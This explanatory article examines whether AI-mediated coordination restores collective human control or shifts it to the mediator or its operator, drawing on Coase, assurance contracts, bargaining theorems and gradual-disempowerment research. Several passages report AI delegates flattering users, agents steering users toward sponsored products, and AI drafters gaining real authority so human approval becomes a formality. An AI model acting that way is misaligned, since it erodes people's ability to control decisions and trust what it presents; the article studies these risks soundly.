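# Does AI-mediated coordination restore collective human control or move it elsewhere?

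## Why groups that could control an outcome often do not

AI-mediated coordination is the use of AI systems to help a group of people reach a joint decision and keep to it. Some of these systems run pledge drives, some bargain for individuals, and some condense thousands of opinions into one statement. The subject draws on the old question in economics of why people who would all gain from an agreement so often fail to make one. It also draws on a newer worry among AI researchers that people may gradually lose influence over the institutions they live under. Writers disagree about whether such systems give groups control they lacked or hand control to the system and whoever runs it.

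### Coordination costs

Coordination costs are the time, effort and money it takes people to find each other, agree on something and hold each other to it. The idea goes back to the British economist Ronald Coase, who as a student could not see why firms existed and needed managers to coordinate production if, as his teacher held, prices already did so. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled that by the summer of 1932 he had found the answer, which was that using the market has costs. People must discover prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, inspect goods and settle disputes. When these costs exceed the gains from an exchange, the exchange does not take place.

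Economists call these transaction costs. In *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, Coase (1988) adopted the economist Carl Dahlman's division of them into search and information costs, bargaining and decision costs, and policing and enforcement costs. The term "coordination costs" covers the same categories in groups that may not be trading anything, such as neighbours, voters or strikers.

Whether a group can make a deal depends heavily on how many people are involved. Coase's standard case was factory smoke. Suppose the smoke bothers 10,000 households, each of which would pay $30 a year to be rid of it, and a filter would cost the factory $100,000 a year. The households value clean air at $300,000, so a deal would leave $200,000 to share. But if it costs $25 per household to make contact, settle a price and collect the money, the deal costs $250,000 to arrange and nobody makes it. At $5 per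 household, it costs $50,000 to arrange and is worth making, even though people want the same things as before.

Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would always agree on the arrangement that creates the most wealth, whoever held the legal rights at the start. Economists call this the Coase theorem. Coase himself regarded it as a step towards studying the real world, where bargaining is costly and the initial arrangement therefore tends to persist.

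Societies often avoid the cost of bargaining by not bargaining at all. Inside a firm, a manager's decision replaces a series of contracts. When smoke affects too many people for any one firm to handle, a government can order factories to fit filters or move. Coase remarked that such methods "save a lot of trouble (for those doing the organizing)", but added that administrators are fallible and have costs of their own, so doing nothing is sometimes better. These methods also give the decision to someone other than the people affected. An AI system that takes over coordination could turn out to be a cheaper way of bargaining or another administrator, and much of the dispute over AI mediation is about which it would be.

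### A block of flats

Flat owners in England and Wales typically hold a long lease, while a landlord owns the building and often chooses the company that manages it. The "right to manage" lets leaseholders take over the management if the owners of at least half the flats join the claim. Suppose thirty owners in a block of forty flats find the managing company slow and expensive. They have more than the twenty needed for a claim, and they pay the service charges that fund the management.

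Leaseholders who have the right to take over the management of their building often do not use it. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, reported on this right to manage (RTM) in July 2020. The UK government's *Reforming the leasehold and commonhold systems in England and Wales* cites the Commission's finding that leaseholders often want a larger part in running their buildings but find they cannot have it. During its consultation, the Commission heard that leaseholders had to pay most of the landlord's costs, that small procedural errors could delay or defeat a claim, and that information such as the insurance history arrived late. Several respondents in the *RTM Leaseholder Survey Analysis* (2025) thought that leaseholders, and even their solicitors, knew too little about the right. Others described obstructive landlords.

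All of Dahlman's costs apply here. Somebody has to track down the owner who lets her flat and lives abroad. The thirty have to agree on a new manager and on how to split the legal bill, and somebody has to chase the neighbour who promised a share and has not paid it. The half-of-all-flats rule adds to the work, but it also protects people who do not agree. The government called it reasonable because it stops a minority from taking over everyone else's building.

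Incentives are a further obstacle. Every owner would benefit from a better manager whether or not she had helped with the organising, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A similar problem can keep people using a product even when no one is stopping them from leaving. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with US college students in which real money was at stake. On the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, TikTok and Instagram made the students better off. Once the measure included the harm that the platforms do to people who stay off them, the result turned negative. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), puts the sample at more than 1,000 and reports that users would pay to have the platforms deactivated across their campus for four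 weeks. The evidence covers only students and two apps, but it measures in money a problem that is otherwise easy to dismiss as grumbling. People who could leave together keep spending time and attention on something they would pay to remove.

Easier bargaining may not be enough to give such groups control. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm's automation harms the others through the market for their products, but automating is the more profitable choice for each firm whatever the rest do, and even effortless negotiation leaves that incentive intact. How far this differs from the difficulty of coordinating depends on whether that difficulty includes enforcing agreements. If the firms could enforce a contract without difficulty, breaking it would no longer be profitable. But each firm would still do best if the others signed and it did not, and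 easier negotiation would not change that. Assurance contracts, which are pledges that bind only if enough others pledge too, are one attempt to deal with this problem.

### What counts as collective control

A group can therefore hold the votes without having control. Collective control is a group's ability to make an outcome follow what its members want, so that if they had wanted something else, the outcome would have been different. Suppose the owners of the flats want a new lift and the building gets one. They control the decision if the building would have got cheaper cleaning had they wanted that instead. If it would have got the lift anyway, they do not control the decision, even if they are pleased with the lift.

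*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in a similar way. A person or group is in control if it can choose realistic goals and reliably reach them, provided that success was "not a foregone conclusion". Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get what she wants, but she has no control over it. Under this definition, a group that cannot come together to choose its goals also lacks control, which roughly describes the thirty dissatisfied owners.

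Having control is different from getting a good outcome. A conscientious landlord may run the building better than the owners would, while owners who have control may choose a terrible manager. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation.

A group can also have formal approval without control. Chinese emperors had the final say over policy, but they could not read every report from a large territory. Officials who decided which reports reached the throne first, or who drafted the replies, had lasting influence over what the emperor approved. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, uses this history to distinguish the right to decide from the capacity to process the information a decision is based on. A residents' meeting that votes on the only budget in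 front of it has the right to decide but little control over what the budget contains. Political scientists call the power to decide which options people choose between, and in what order, agenda control.

The test has limits. Control comes in degrees, because an outcome may respond to some wants and not others, and researchers have proposed various formal measures of influence. The test also takes the wants as given, so a manager who talks the owners out of wanting a lift and then does not install one still passes. This weakness matters when the intermediary is a persuasive AI system.

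### The gradual disempowerment argument

People also have influence that they never organised. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that explicit and implicit human influence have kept economies, cultures and states serving people fairly well. People exert explicit influence when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more. It comes from these systems' dependence on human labour and thought, which means they cannot neglect people too badly without damaging themselves. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. States that needed taxes, soldiers and skilled workers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs human police, who may refuse an order.

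AI reduces the need that firms and governments have for people. As AI systems take over more of the work, competition pushes firms and governments to use them in place of people, because those that hold back lose ground to those that do not. Changes in the economy also affect politics and culture, since companies can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion. A state that taxes AI profits and shares them out would protect incomes, but its citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power. Elections could continue while voters, and even politicians, lose influence over important decisions. In the extreme case, people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe.

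The best historical evidence that people could gradually lose influence to AI is the "rentier state", which lives on oil revenue or similar income and can ignore its citizens more than a state that taxes them. This comparison supports the claim that people would lose some influence better than the claim that they would lose all of it, since every state so far has needed human soldiers and officials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that the loss of influence could begin before machines replace anyone. According to the study, people will probably first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, which may win on efficiency even if their work departs from the values that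 people working without AI would have expressed.

People can have implicit influence without organising. A government that needs engineers, for example, will build universities whether or not any engineer asks. Strikes, boycotts and election campaigns are harder to use because people have to organise them. If implicit influence weakens, people will have to rely more on these methods. Easier coordination would help, but only while people still have something others need, because even a perfectly organised strike achieves little against an employer who no longer needs the workers.

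Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for people to coordinate and so to resist. Yet their remedies include AI delegates that would advocate faithfully for people's interests and keep up with machine competition, along with tools for collective cooperation and bargaining. Their open research problems include how to distinguish AI that augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. This is the central question for AI-mediated coordination, because a system that helps a group act can also reduce the group's control over its decisions.

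### Mediators, operators and delegates

The mediator is the AI system through which a group's members reach a joint decision, whether it summarises, proposes, matches or bargains. In the block of flats, it might ask each of the forty owners what they would accept, draft a plan and collect the signatures. The operator is the company, government or other body that trains, configures or runs the mediator. The same software could serve rather different ends depending on whether the owners hire it themselves or the landlord supplies it.

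A delegate is an AI agent that speaks, votes or bargains for one person. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, imagines a delegate that knows its user will tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, and bargains with the neighbours' delegates accordingly. The economics is plausible. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. They also warn that the combined result may be poor even if everyone has good reason to adopt an agent.

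Users usually don't operate their own delegates, and they may know little about what the operator has built. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* describes a customer who is happy with the price an agent found but cannot tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent had an incentive to promote sponsored products.

On one view, AI mediation restores control that coordination costs had prevented groups from exercising. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition to name their price for a factory's emissions. Each resident could switch providers if her agent served her badly.

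The other view is that control passes to the mediator or its operator, because whoever selects the information and drafts the options shapes the result. People may keep the final say, as Niu's emperors did, but end up approving decisions that took shape before they saw them.

The two views differ on who shapes what groups agree to, whether people actually control the delegates that act for them, and whether a group can leave a mediator it no longer wants.

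## The case that cheaper coordination gives control back to people

Optimists about AI mediation think a great many groups are in the position of the thirty flat owners, who know what they want and already have the right to get it. If software did the organising for a few pounds, the owners could use that right, and other groups could take back decisions they now leave to managers and officials.

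### Bargaining in place of planning

Krier makes the boldest version of the argument. He says personal AI agents could negotiate solutions to problems that governments now handle with blunt rules. These problems are externalities, the effects of one person's actions on others that no price reflects. In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that externalities are the norm wherever information is imperfect, which is nearly everywhere, and the usual conclusion is that governments must regulate. Krier objects that the rules come out blunt because a planner cannot know how much each household minds a noise or needs a parking space. In his view, people put up with such rules because they had no way to strike millions of separate bargains.

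One of Krier's examples is a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent posts a high price for diesel lorries using the street, and a delivery company's agent works out whether to pay the residents or reroute the lorry. If a neighbour goes into labour and needs the quickest route to hospital, the other agents drop their price to nothing. No official has to foresee either case. Krier expects escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part, to settle most of these bargains without a lawsuit. Courts would deal with companies that agree to pay and then refuse.

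He would let money decide commercial matters such as delivery routes, but give residents equal votes on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. The two are hard to keep separate, and even his own example of a developer who wants to put up an ugly building uses prices.

That example also raises the problem of holdouts. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, a single owner can block the deal by demanding far too much. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the least she would accept and the software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same price for everyone. He argues that padding your figure cannot increase your payment and may kill the deal. This is true for most owners, but not for the likely holdout, who enters the highest figure. If everybody has to consent, the common price cannot be lower than her figure,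 so she can raise her own payment by padding it.

Krier has two further defences. Owners who keep naming extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a fee in proportion to their claim. For example, someone who values her house at $10 million to block a development would also pay tax on $10 million. A coalition that vetoes a project would have to compensate the people who lose out. Both measures would penalise stonewalling, but owners who like to stonewall won't volunteer for them, so some authority has to impose them, and the scheme then looks less like free bargaining.

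People keep a good deal of control under this arrangement. The law limits what any agent may do, the provider's terms limit it further, and within those limits the user can tune the agent to her own values and keep its profile of her private. Voters would still settle the starting entitlements, such as whether residents have a right to quiet or their neighbours a right to make noise. Krier admits that these entitlements matter a great deal. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, and people generally ask far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Making bargaining easier therefore doesn't cancel the advantage of starting with the right. Krier also concedes that agents could help residents block new housing on an unprecedented scale, that poorer people may need subsidised agents, and that bargaining is useless against somebody who wants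 to release a pathogen, so stopping such a person remains the state's job.

The state poses another difficulty for Krier's argument. Those who hold political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later, because no court stands above them to enforce the promise. His answer is openness, through automated audits of public spending and public records of what everyone has agreed. These would help citizens notice a broken promise, but citizens would still need a way to make the government keep it.

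Readers of the essay, which the Cosmos Institute published, raised more practical objections. One pointed out that friction can be useful, since the effort someone puts into a job application is evidence that she wants the job. Another doubted that companies would negotiate with every customer's agent, even if refusing risked losing a whole coalition of customers, and thought that people would need fairly large intermediary institutions to bargain for them. If so, the residents would get a powerful representative but would then have to keep control of it.

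A British public agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), backs a similar vision through its Scaling Trust programme. In the programme's thesis, Obadia (2026) describes AI agents that would represent people faithfully and continuously adjust to what their users want. With little effort, the agents would mobilise others, negotiate with them and verify that they had kept their promises. Obadia contrasts a single all-knowing AI with many agents, each with its own objectives and its own user's private information. If that came about, no one system could settle an outcome alone, which would be a safeguard for collective control as long as the agents were faithful.

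### Markets too demanding for people to run

Shahidi and colleagues, economists writing about markets, are more guarded. They expect people to use AI agents for the reasons they now use estate agents and headhunters: the agent is better at the job, its time is cheaper, or the client would rather stay anonymous. An AI agent can also keep going where a person would give up. For example, it could start bargaining over summer rentals in January and run dozens of negotiations at once.

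Their most interesting claim is that agents could put into practice some market rules that economists have admired for decades but rarely been able to use. One is the deferred acceptance algorithm, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a labour market, each job seeker first applies to her favourite employer. Employers provisionally hold the best applicants they have room for and reject the rest, who then apply to the next employer on their lists. The matches become final when nobody has an application left to make. No job seeker and employer will then both prefer each other to their final matches, and job seekers gain nothing by lying about their rankings.

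Everyone has to rank a huge number of options, but an AI agent could build that ranking from a one-paragraph description. It could also notice that a house buyer keeps choosing places near parks, and ask her whether green space matters more to her than she had realised. Outcomes would then depend on many more of people's actual wants than on a platform that shows everyone the same "best" candidates.

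An agent's mistakes could also affect what its user ends up with. Shahidi and colleagues note that a home seller mostly cares about price and speed, whereas a buyer may care about a dozen things, and small errors about each can add up to the wrong house. They expect people to delegate first where their preferences are simple, and they think a good agent has to stop and ask at the right times. The user's control depends heavily on this, because if the agent never asks, she can steer it only through the instructions she thought to give at the start.

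Agents could also ask questions that people are afraid to ask. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but worry about what the employer would infer from the question. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every legally permitted question, the employer learns nothing about the applicant when her agent asks about leave.

Shahidi and colleagues list several ways cheaper coordination could go wrong. When applications take no effort to write, employers receive more than they can handle, even though each applicant had good reason to apply. Firms that learn exactly what a customer wants can charge her more for it. A platform may also require customers to use its own agent, which may steer them towards choices that benefit the platform. An agent that users bring themselves should be better aligned with them, but platforms might restrict its access. The paper calls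 the net effect on welfare an open empirical question.

### Tools for groups

Most of Krier's agents serve individuals. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, focuses more on tools for groups in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. In its design for facilitation, an AI system privately interviews between 3 and 300 people and maps where they agree and disagree. It identifies who is likely to know something that would change this map, follows up with them, and then drafts a proposal. People would still have a say, because they can approve the draft or complain about it, and the system revises it until it has as much support as possible. Forethought thinks this is already fairly feasible, and cites the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements, as an early version.

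| Sketch | What the AI would do | What people would keep | Problems that Forethought admits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitation | Interview members, map disagreements, draft proposals | Approving a draft or sending it back | Members may lie or try to manipulate the system |
| Negotiation | Bargain for each side through a neutral AI mediator | Answering questions on important points and judging the proposal | Security is too weak for high stakes, and delegates may please their users instead of serving them |
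| Arbitration | Read the contract, gather evidence, decide the dispute, release money from escrow | Opting in, confirming how the AI reads the contract, appealing to human auditors or a court | Current systems lack the judgement and provable neutrality for serious cases |
| Matchmaking | Build private profiles of what people want and search for partners | Choosing what data to share and, in the simpler versions, whether to follow up a match | Surveillance if the data is too open, collusion if it is too secret |
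| Monitoring | Inspect one party's confidential records and report only conclusions | Choosing the auditor and its questions | The useful versions need very high reliability |

A variant of the monitoring tool would use AI systems to compare what a public body tells the public with its internal records and flag discrepancies for human reviewers. Forethought gives the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty Horizon accounting system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. A group can control an institution only if it can find out what the institution is doing, so this oversight adds to collective control even though it involves no bargaining.

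Forethought acknowledges that these tools would also help people with bad intentions. Companies could collude against the public, criminals could organise, and a small group could plan a coup. It still thinks accelerating some versions is worthwhile on balance, partly because AI developers may need better ways of making agreements to avoid racing each other, and partly because society could use the same tools to organise against abuses. It also thinks that someone will build them anyway, and that by default the wealthy may benefit first. This position is more modest than Krier's. Easier coordination strengthens whichever groups use it, and small cliques with clear interests already organise better than large publics, so the public will catch up only if the tools help it more than they help the cliques.

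### A pledge that binds only if others pledge

Assurance contracts are older than any of these proposals, and their arithmetic shows fairly exactly what cheaper coordination can and cannot do. Suppose a shared building needs a £6,000 repair, and each of its 100 residents values the repair at £100. Together they value it at £10,000, so they ought to have it done. If somebody just asks each resident for a £60 donation, a resident has two reasons to keep her money. Too few others may give, so that her donation is wasted, or enough may give without her, so that she gets the repair for nothing.

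Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, stressed that free riding is a different problem from fearing that others won't contribute. Even people who would never knowingly free ride will hold back if they expect others to hold back, because they don't want to waste effort on a project they expect to fail. An assurance contract removes this fear. The organiser asks all 100 residents to pledge £60 and refunds everyone who pledged if even one refuses. Pledging therefore can't leave a resident worse off, and if all the others pledge, she gains £40 by joining them.

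The weakness of the contract is that a resident who pledges gains nothing if the project fails. A resident who expects someone else to refuse therefore has no reason to pledge, and if two or more residents think this way, none of them can rescue the project alone. In Tabarrok's analysis, a group of 25 has over 33 million possible equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which no one can do better by changing her own. Only one of them produces the public good. If pledging takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, people who expect the project to fail have a positive reason to stay at home.

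Tabarrok's remedy was the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser refunds all pledges if the project fails and adds a bonus, say £5. A resident who expects the others to refuse will gain £5 by pledging, and one who expects them all to pledge will gain £40. Pledging is strictly better whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy, even if signing up takes time and trouble she values at £1. Everyone therefore pledges, and the organiser never has to pay the bonus. Tabarrok compares this to a guarantee on bank deposits, which can prevent a run on the bank and so never cost anything.

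The table shows what one resident gains, in pounds, under three sets of terms.

| Terms | What the other 99 do | She pledges | She stays out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 must pledge £60, refund on failure | All pledge | 40 | 0 |
| | At least one refuses | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 must pledge £60, refund plus £5 on failure | All pledge | 40 | 0 |
| | At least one refuses | 5 | 0 |
| 80 must pledge £75, refund plus £5 on failure | 78 or fewer pledge | 5 | 0 |
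| | Exactly 79 pledge | 25 | 0 |
| | 80 or more pledge | 25 | 100 |

Whoever sets the price decides who benefits. A for-profit organiser could ask each resident for £99.99 instead of £60. Pledging would still be each resident's best choice, and almost all of the £4,000 surplus would go to the organiser. Tabarrok argues that competition between organisers would push the price down to cost. He adds in a note that residents would then need some limited coordination to pick the best offer, so the contract does not entirely remove the need to coordinate.

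### When some residents can stay out

Requiring every signature makes pledging the dominant strategy, but it also makes the contract fragile, because a real building of a hundred households nearly always has someone who values the repair at less than they would have to pay. Suppose one resident values it at only £40. She would lose £20 if it went ahead at £60, so she refuses to sign once everyone else has. The other 99 miss out on £3,960 between them, and the organiser owes them £495 in bonuses.

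The project could go ahead without everyone, but free-riding would then return, as the last rows of the table show. If 80 pledges of £75 are enough, up to twenty residents can stay out and the work still gets its £6,000. Once 80 others have pledged, a resident who stays out gains £100 and one who pledges gains £25. The bonus keeps total failure from being stable, because when pledges are well short of 80, any resident can profit by adding hers. In theory exactly 80 residents sign, but the theory doesn't determine which 80, and every resident would rather be one of the twenty who don't.

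The bonus matters a great deal if residents cannot talk to each other. Suppose each resident pledges with the same probability, set so that pledging and staying out are equally attractive. Without a bonus, the number who sign almost never reaches 80. With the £5 bonus, it does about one time in ten. A £25 bonus raises that to about three times in ten, but leaves the organiser liable for up to £1,975.

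The organiser's task is even harder when it is unclear how much people value the project. In one case Tabarrok analyses, residents' valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the organiser knows only that spread. Even if the work costs nothing, a profit-seeking organiser with a large group does best by requiring about half its members to sign, and the project then succeeds only half the time. If valuations are close together, the project nearly always succeeds. The task is also easier when the organiser can exclude non-payers, as with a toll bridge, because people who refuse to sign get nothing, which makes signing their best choice at any threshold.

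### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

Experiments support the main idea, though the results are less tidy than the theory. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) put students at Purdue University into groups of ten and gave each student a private value for a project, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. Each group had two minutes to pledge a total of 300. If it succeeded, every student received her value whether or not she had pledged. The members' values always added up to at least 469, so every project was worth funding.

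With a plain refund, groups funded 43.5% of the projects. Adding a bonus worth 20% of each student's pledge, paid if the project wasn't funded, raised this to 60.5%. When only pledges from the first minute earned the bonus, the rate was 67.0%, although the difference between the two bonus schemes was not statistically significant.

With plain refunds, campaigns that started slowly tended to collapse because students who saw others holding back did the same, and failed campaigns fell short of the target by an average of 86. With a bonus available throughout, students often waited until the last seconds and then narrowly missed the target, by an average of 29. Success rates declined over the session under every scheme. Even the best scheme left a third of worthwhile projects unfunded, roughly what one would expect when a group can succeed without all of its members.

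Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports a later experiment by the same three economists on the holdout problem that worried Krier. Players owned separate assets, such as neighbouring plots, and chose in each round whether to accept an offer for theirs. The sale went through only if the number of owners who accepted reached a threshold, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. In the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus increased the number of agreements to sell by 35%, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often with the bonus as without it.

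Refunds alone seem to do much less. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) found in *No Refund, No Problem* that automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly compared with no refunds. Their game differed from the Purdue one, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the finding fits the prediction that removing the risk of loss does not by itself give people a reason to act.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a residents' association, because most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people played for small sums with values the experimenters assigned. Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) did test a version outside the laboratory, in a pilot that raised money from individuals to pay farmers for environmentally better practices. Real use appears to be rare. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* attributes this to the people who make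 public goods mostly never having heard of the idea. Cason and colleagues note that organisers may not want to risk their own money on the bonuses, which would be a less flattering explanation.

### What AI would add to a pledge

An organiser who wants to use such a contract has to estimate how much people value the project, choose a price and a threshold, find the signatories, and make sure the contractor does the work. AI could help with all of this. Agents that know their users could help the organiser estimate much more accurately what residents would pay, which would reduce the risk of owing bonuses on a project that was never going to succeed. Matchmaking tools could find the people who would benefit. Forethought suggests that something like a dominant assurance contract could also fund the search for groups that do not exist yet. Once the work is finished, an AI inspector could check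 photographs and invoices before the escrow account releases the money.

Good estimates would also let the organiser charge people different prices. The resident who values the repair at £40 could pay £30, and the other 99 about £60.30 each. All 100 would come out ahead, and the organiser could keep the unanimity rule that makes pledging the dominant strategy. A human organiser could hardly manage this for a hundred households.

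But if people who value a good less pay less for it, everyone has a reason to understate how much they value it. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) presents refund bonuses as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1954 that people will understate how much they want public goods, so no decentralised pricing system can supply the right amount. The bonus answers only part of his argument. Tabarrok distinguished at the outset between getting people to contribute and getting them to reveal what they want, and addressed only the first. An AI system that sets personal prices brings back the problem of getting people to reveal what they want.

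A mediator has less power when people agree on the terms in advance. Suppose the residents have agreed that 100 people must sign, that each will pay £60, and that each will get £5 back if the scheme fails. Software that collects the pledges then has nothing to decide, however capable it is, and any resident can check the result by counting. If the software also chooses the terms, it has considerable discretion. Moving from 100 pledges of £60 to 80 pledges of £75, for example, means twenty people pay nothing. If it sets individual prices, it decides how the residents share a surplus of £4,000, using estimates they may be unable to check.

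Somebody has to propose the repair before any of this can happen. According to notes on a talk by Tabarrok in the Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, such contracts work when people already know what the public good is and only need to contribute. The notes recommend quadratic funding for discovering what people want. A dominant assurance contract for a new roof will probably produce a new roof, even if most residents would rather have had the lift mended but nobody offered them that contract. A group could keep control of the agenda by voting on the project and the terms and leaving only the legwork to the AI system, but the terms would be cruder and more projects would fail.

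### Why free bargaining can still fail

Private information can prevent worthwhile deals, as can expense and bad terms. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered a buyer and a seller who each know privately what a good is worth to them, where neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. They proved that, even if talking, drafting and enforcing cost nothing, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal if both sides take part voluntarily, act in their own interest and receive no outside subsidy.

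Suppose a man would close his noisy workshop at weekends for some sum between £0 and £100, and his neighbour would pay some sum in the same range for the quiet. Each knows only his or her own figure, and all figures are equally likely. A deal is worthwhile whenever her figure is higher than his, which happens half the time. But she has a reason to understate her figure and he to overstate his, so they will sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited both. Under the best procedure that needs no outside subsidy, they agree only when her figure exceeds his by at least £25, which happens about 28% of the time. The deals they lose are the less valuable ones, so they lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

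Both of them can be given a reason to be honest. If the neighbour pays only what the workshop owner needs, and he receives everything she would have been willing to pay, neither gains by lying. Somebody then has to cover the difference on every deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no cleverer scheme avoids the need for a subsidy. Groups face similar limits. *Positive Sum microstructure design is the last bottleneck*, a forum post on market design, presents the theorem alongside a related result for decisions that involve payments: no general rule can be efficient, make honesty everyone's best policy and balance its own budget.

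Forethought accepts that such theorems apply to its negotiation tool, and that parties will sometimes do better by misleading the mediator. It hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps, or in which people find it hard to tell when it would. One argument for this hope is that the theorems assume perfectly rational bargainers, and real ones may not be able to work out the best lie. That may be true of two neighbours, but the argument is weaker if each has an AI delegate, because a capable delegate could work out the best lie.

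Reputation is a better argument. Neighbours deal with each other for years, and they stop believing someone whose claims keep turning out to be false. The theorem still applies to the whole series of dealings, but the loss may be smaller. Negotiating more issues together may also help, because people can trade what they care about less for what they care about more. Some economists also think the losses are small in practice, though one such analysis assumes that each side has only a few possible valuations, and real bargainers can have any number.

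Adding sellers makes a deal easier when they all offer the same thing, because the buyer can walk away from one who exaggerates, but harder when each seller has a veto, as in Krier's example of the developer. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that as the number of owners who must consent grows, the chance of a voluntary deal without a subsidy approaches zero. Faster negotiation does not help with this problem. Societies have usually dealt with it by letting a majority bind the rest, as the right to manage does for leaseholders.

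A mediator could avoid these losses if it knew what everyone really wanted without having to ask. Krier's agents come close, since they learn their users' preferences over a long time, and Forethought suggests using a trusted third party or cryptography to keep such information from leaking to the other side. Such a mediator would know the lowest price the workshop owner would accept and the highest his neighbour would pay. It could find every deal worth making, but it could also set the price anywhere between those two figures and so decide how much each of them gained.

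## The case that control passes to the mediator or its operator

Sceptics of AI mediation see the power to set a price between two neighbours as one case of a wider problem. People may keep the right to decide while somebody or something else shapes the options.

### How approval becomes a formality

Niu calls this the chancellor trap. An organisation has more documents than its decision-makers can read, so it brings in an AI system to retrieve the relevant ones, rank and summarise them, and draft a decision. The draft is fluent and cites what look like the right precedents. Approving it takes a moment, but rejecting it means going back to the original documents, working out another answer and writing it up, which is the work the organisation bought the system to avoid.

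Fear of blame also pushes officials to approve what the system recommends. An official who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong will have to explain why she ignored it, while one who follows it can blame the software. Approval therefore becomes a habit, one that looks more sensible the more reliable the system is. She still signs every decision, but she doesn't see the documents the system left out or the options it never drafted.

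Economists have modelled the same problem. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and her assistant each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the boss finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the assistant finds out, she approves whatever he recommends, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. He then has real authority, even though she could overrule him.

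This effect can be strong. Suppose the owners of a block of flats work out the best repair plan for themselves 20% of the time, and that this plan is worth £100 to them. A mediator finds the plan it rates highest 95% of the time, and that plan is worth £90 to the owners on average. They will approve the mediator's plan in 76% of cases. They are right to do so, because they get about £88 on average, compared with £20 without a mediator.

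However, the owners now have much less reason to investigate. Finding the best plan was worth £100 to them before they had the mediator. Now they can expect £85.50 without doing any work, so finding the best plan adds only £14.50, or about 36p for each of forty owners. Aghion and Tirole observe that a superior has less reason to intervene when several owners share the benefit, and that overload and urgency also give subordinates more real authority. All three conditions apply to a large group in a hurry.

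The owners would also approve plans from a much worse mediator, because even a plan worth only £50 to them would be better than guessing. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that a mediator's drafts match what a group wants.

### The evidence for the chancellor trap

Niu draws historical examples from three Chinese dynasties. At the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest became too frightened to contradict him. After the An Lushan Rebellion, Tang emperors needed to send military orders quickly, so they bypassed the slow civil service and used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If news of a famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect his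 decision.

The most telling case is Ming China, where the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself. No emperor could read everything that then arrived, so a new body of secretaries replaced the prime minister as intermediary, attaching a draft reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a draft or write a different reply, but according to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

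Niu pairs each dynasty with a part of a modern AI system. The Tang messengers correspond to search software that passes only the top few documents to a language model, and the Ming secretaries to the model that writes the draft. These parallels are good, but the Qin one is weaker. Niu compares the frightened courtiers to language models that learn from human ratings to agree with their users, but the courtiers were flattering the chancellor, whereas such a model flatters its user, who corresponds to the emperor. Niu also chose the dynasties because each illustrates one mechanism clearly, so they show that control can move in this way but not how often it does.

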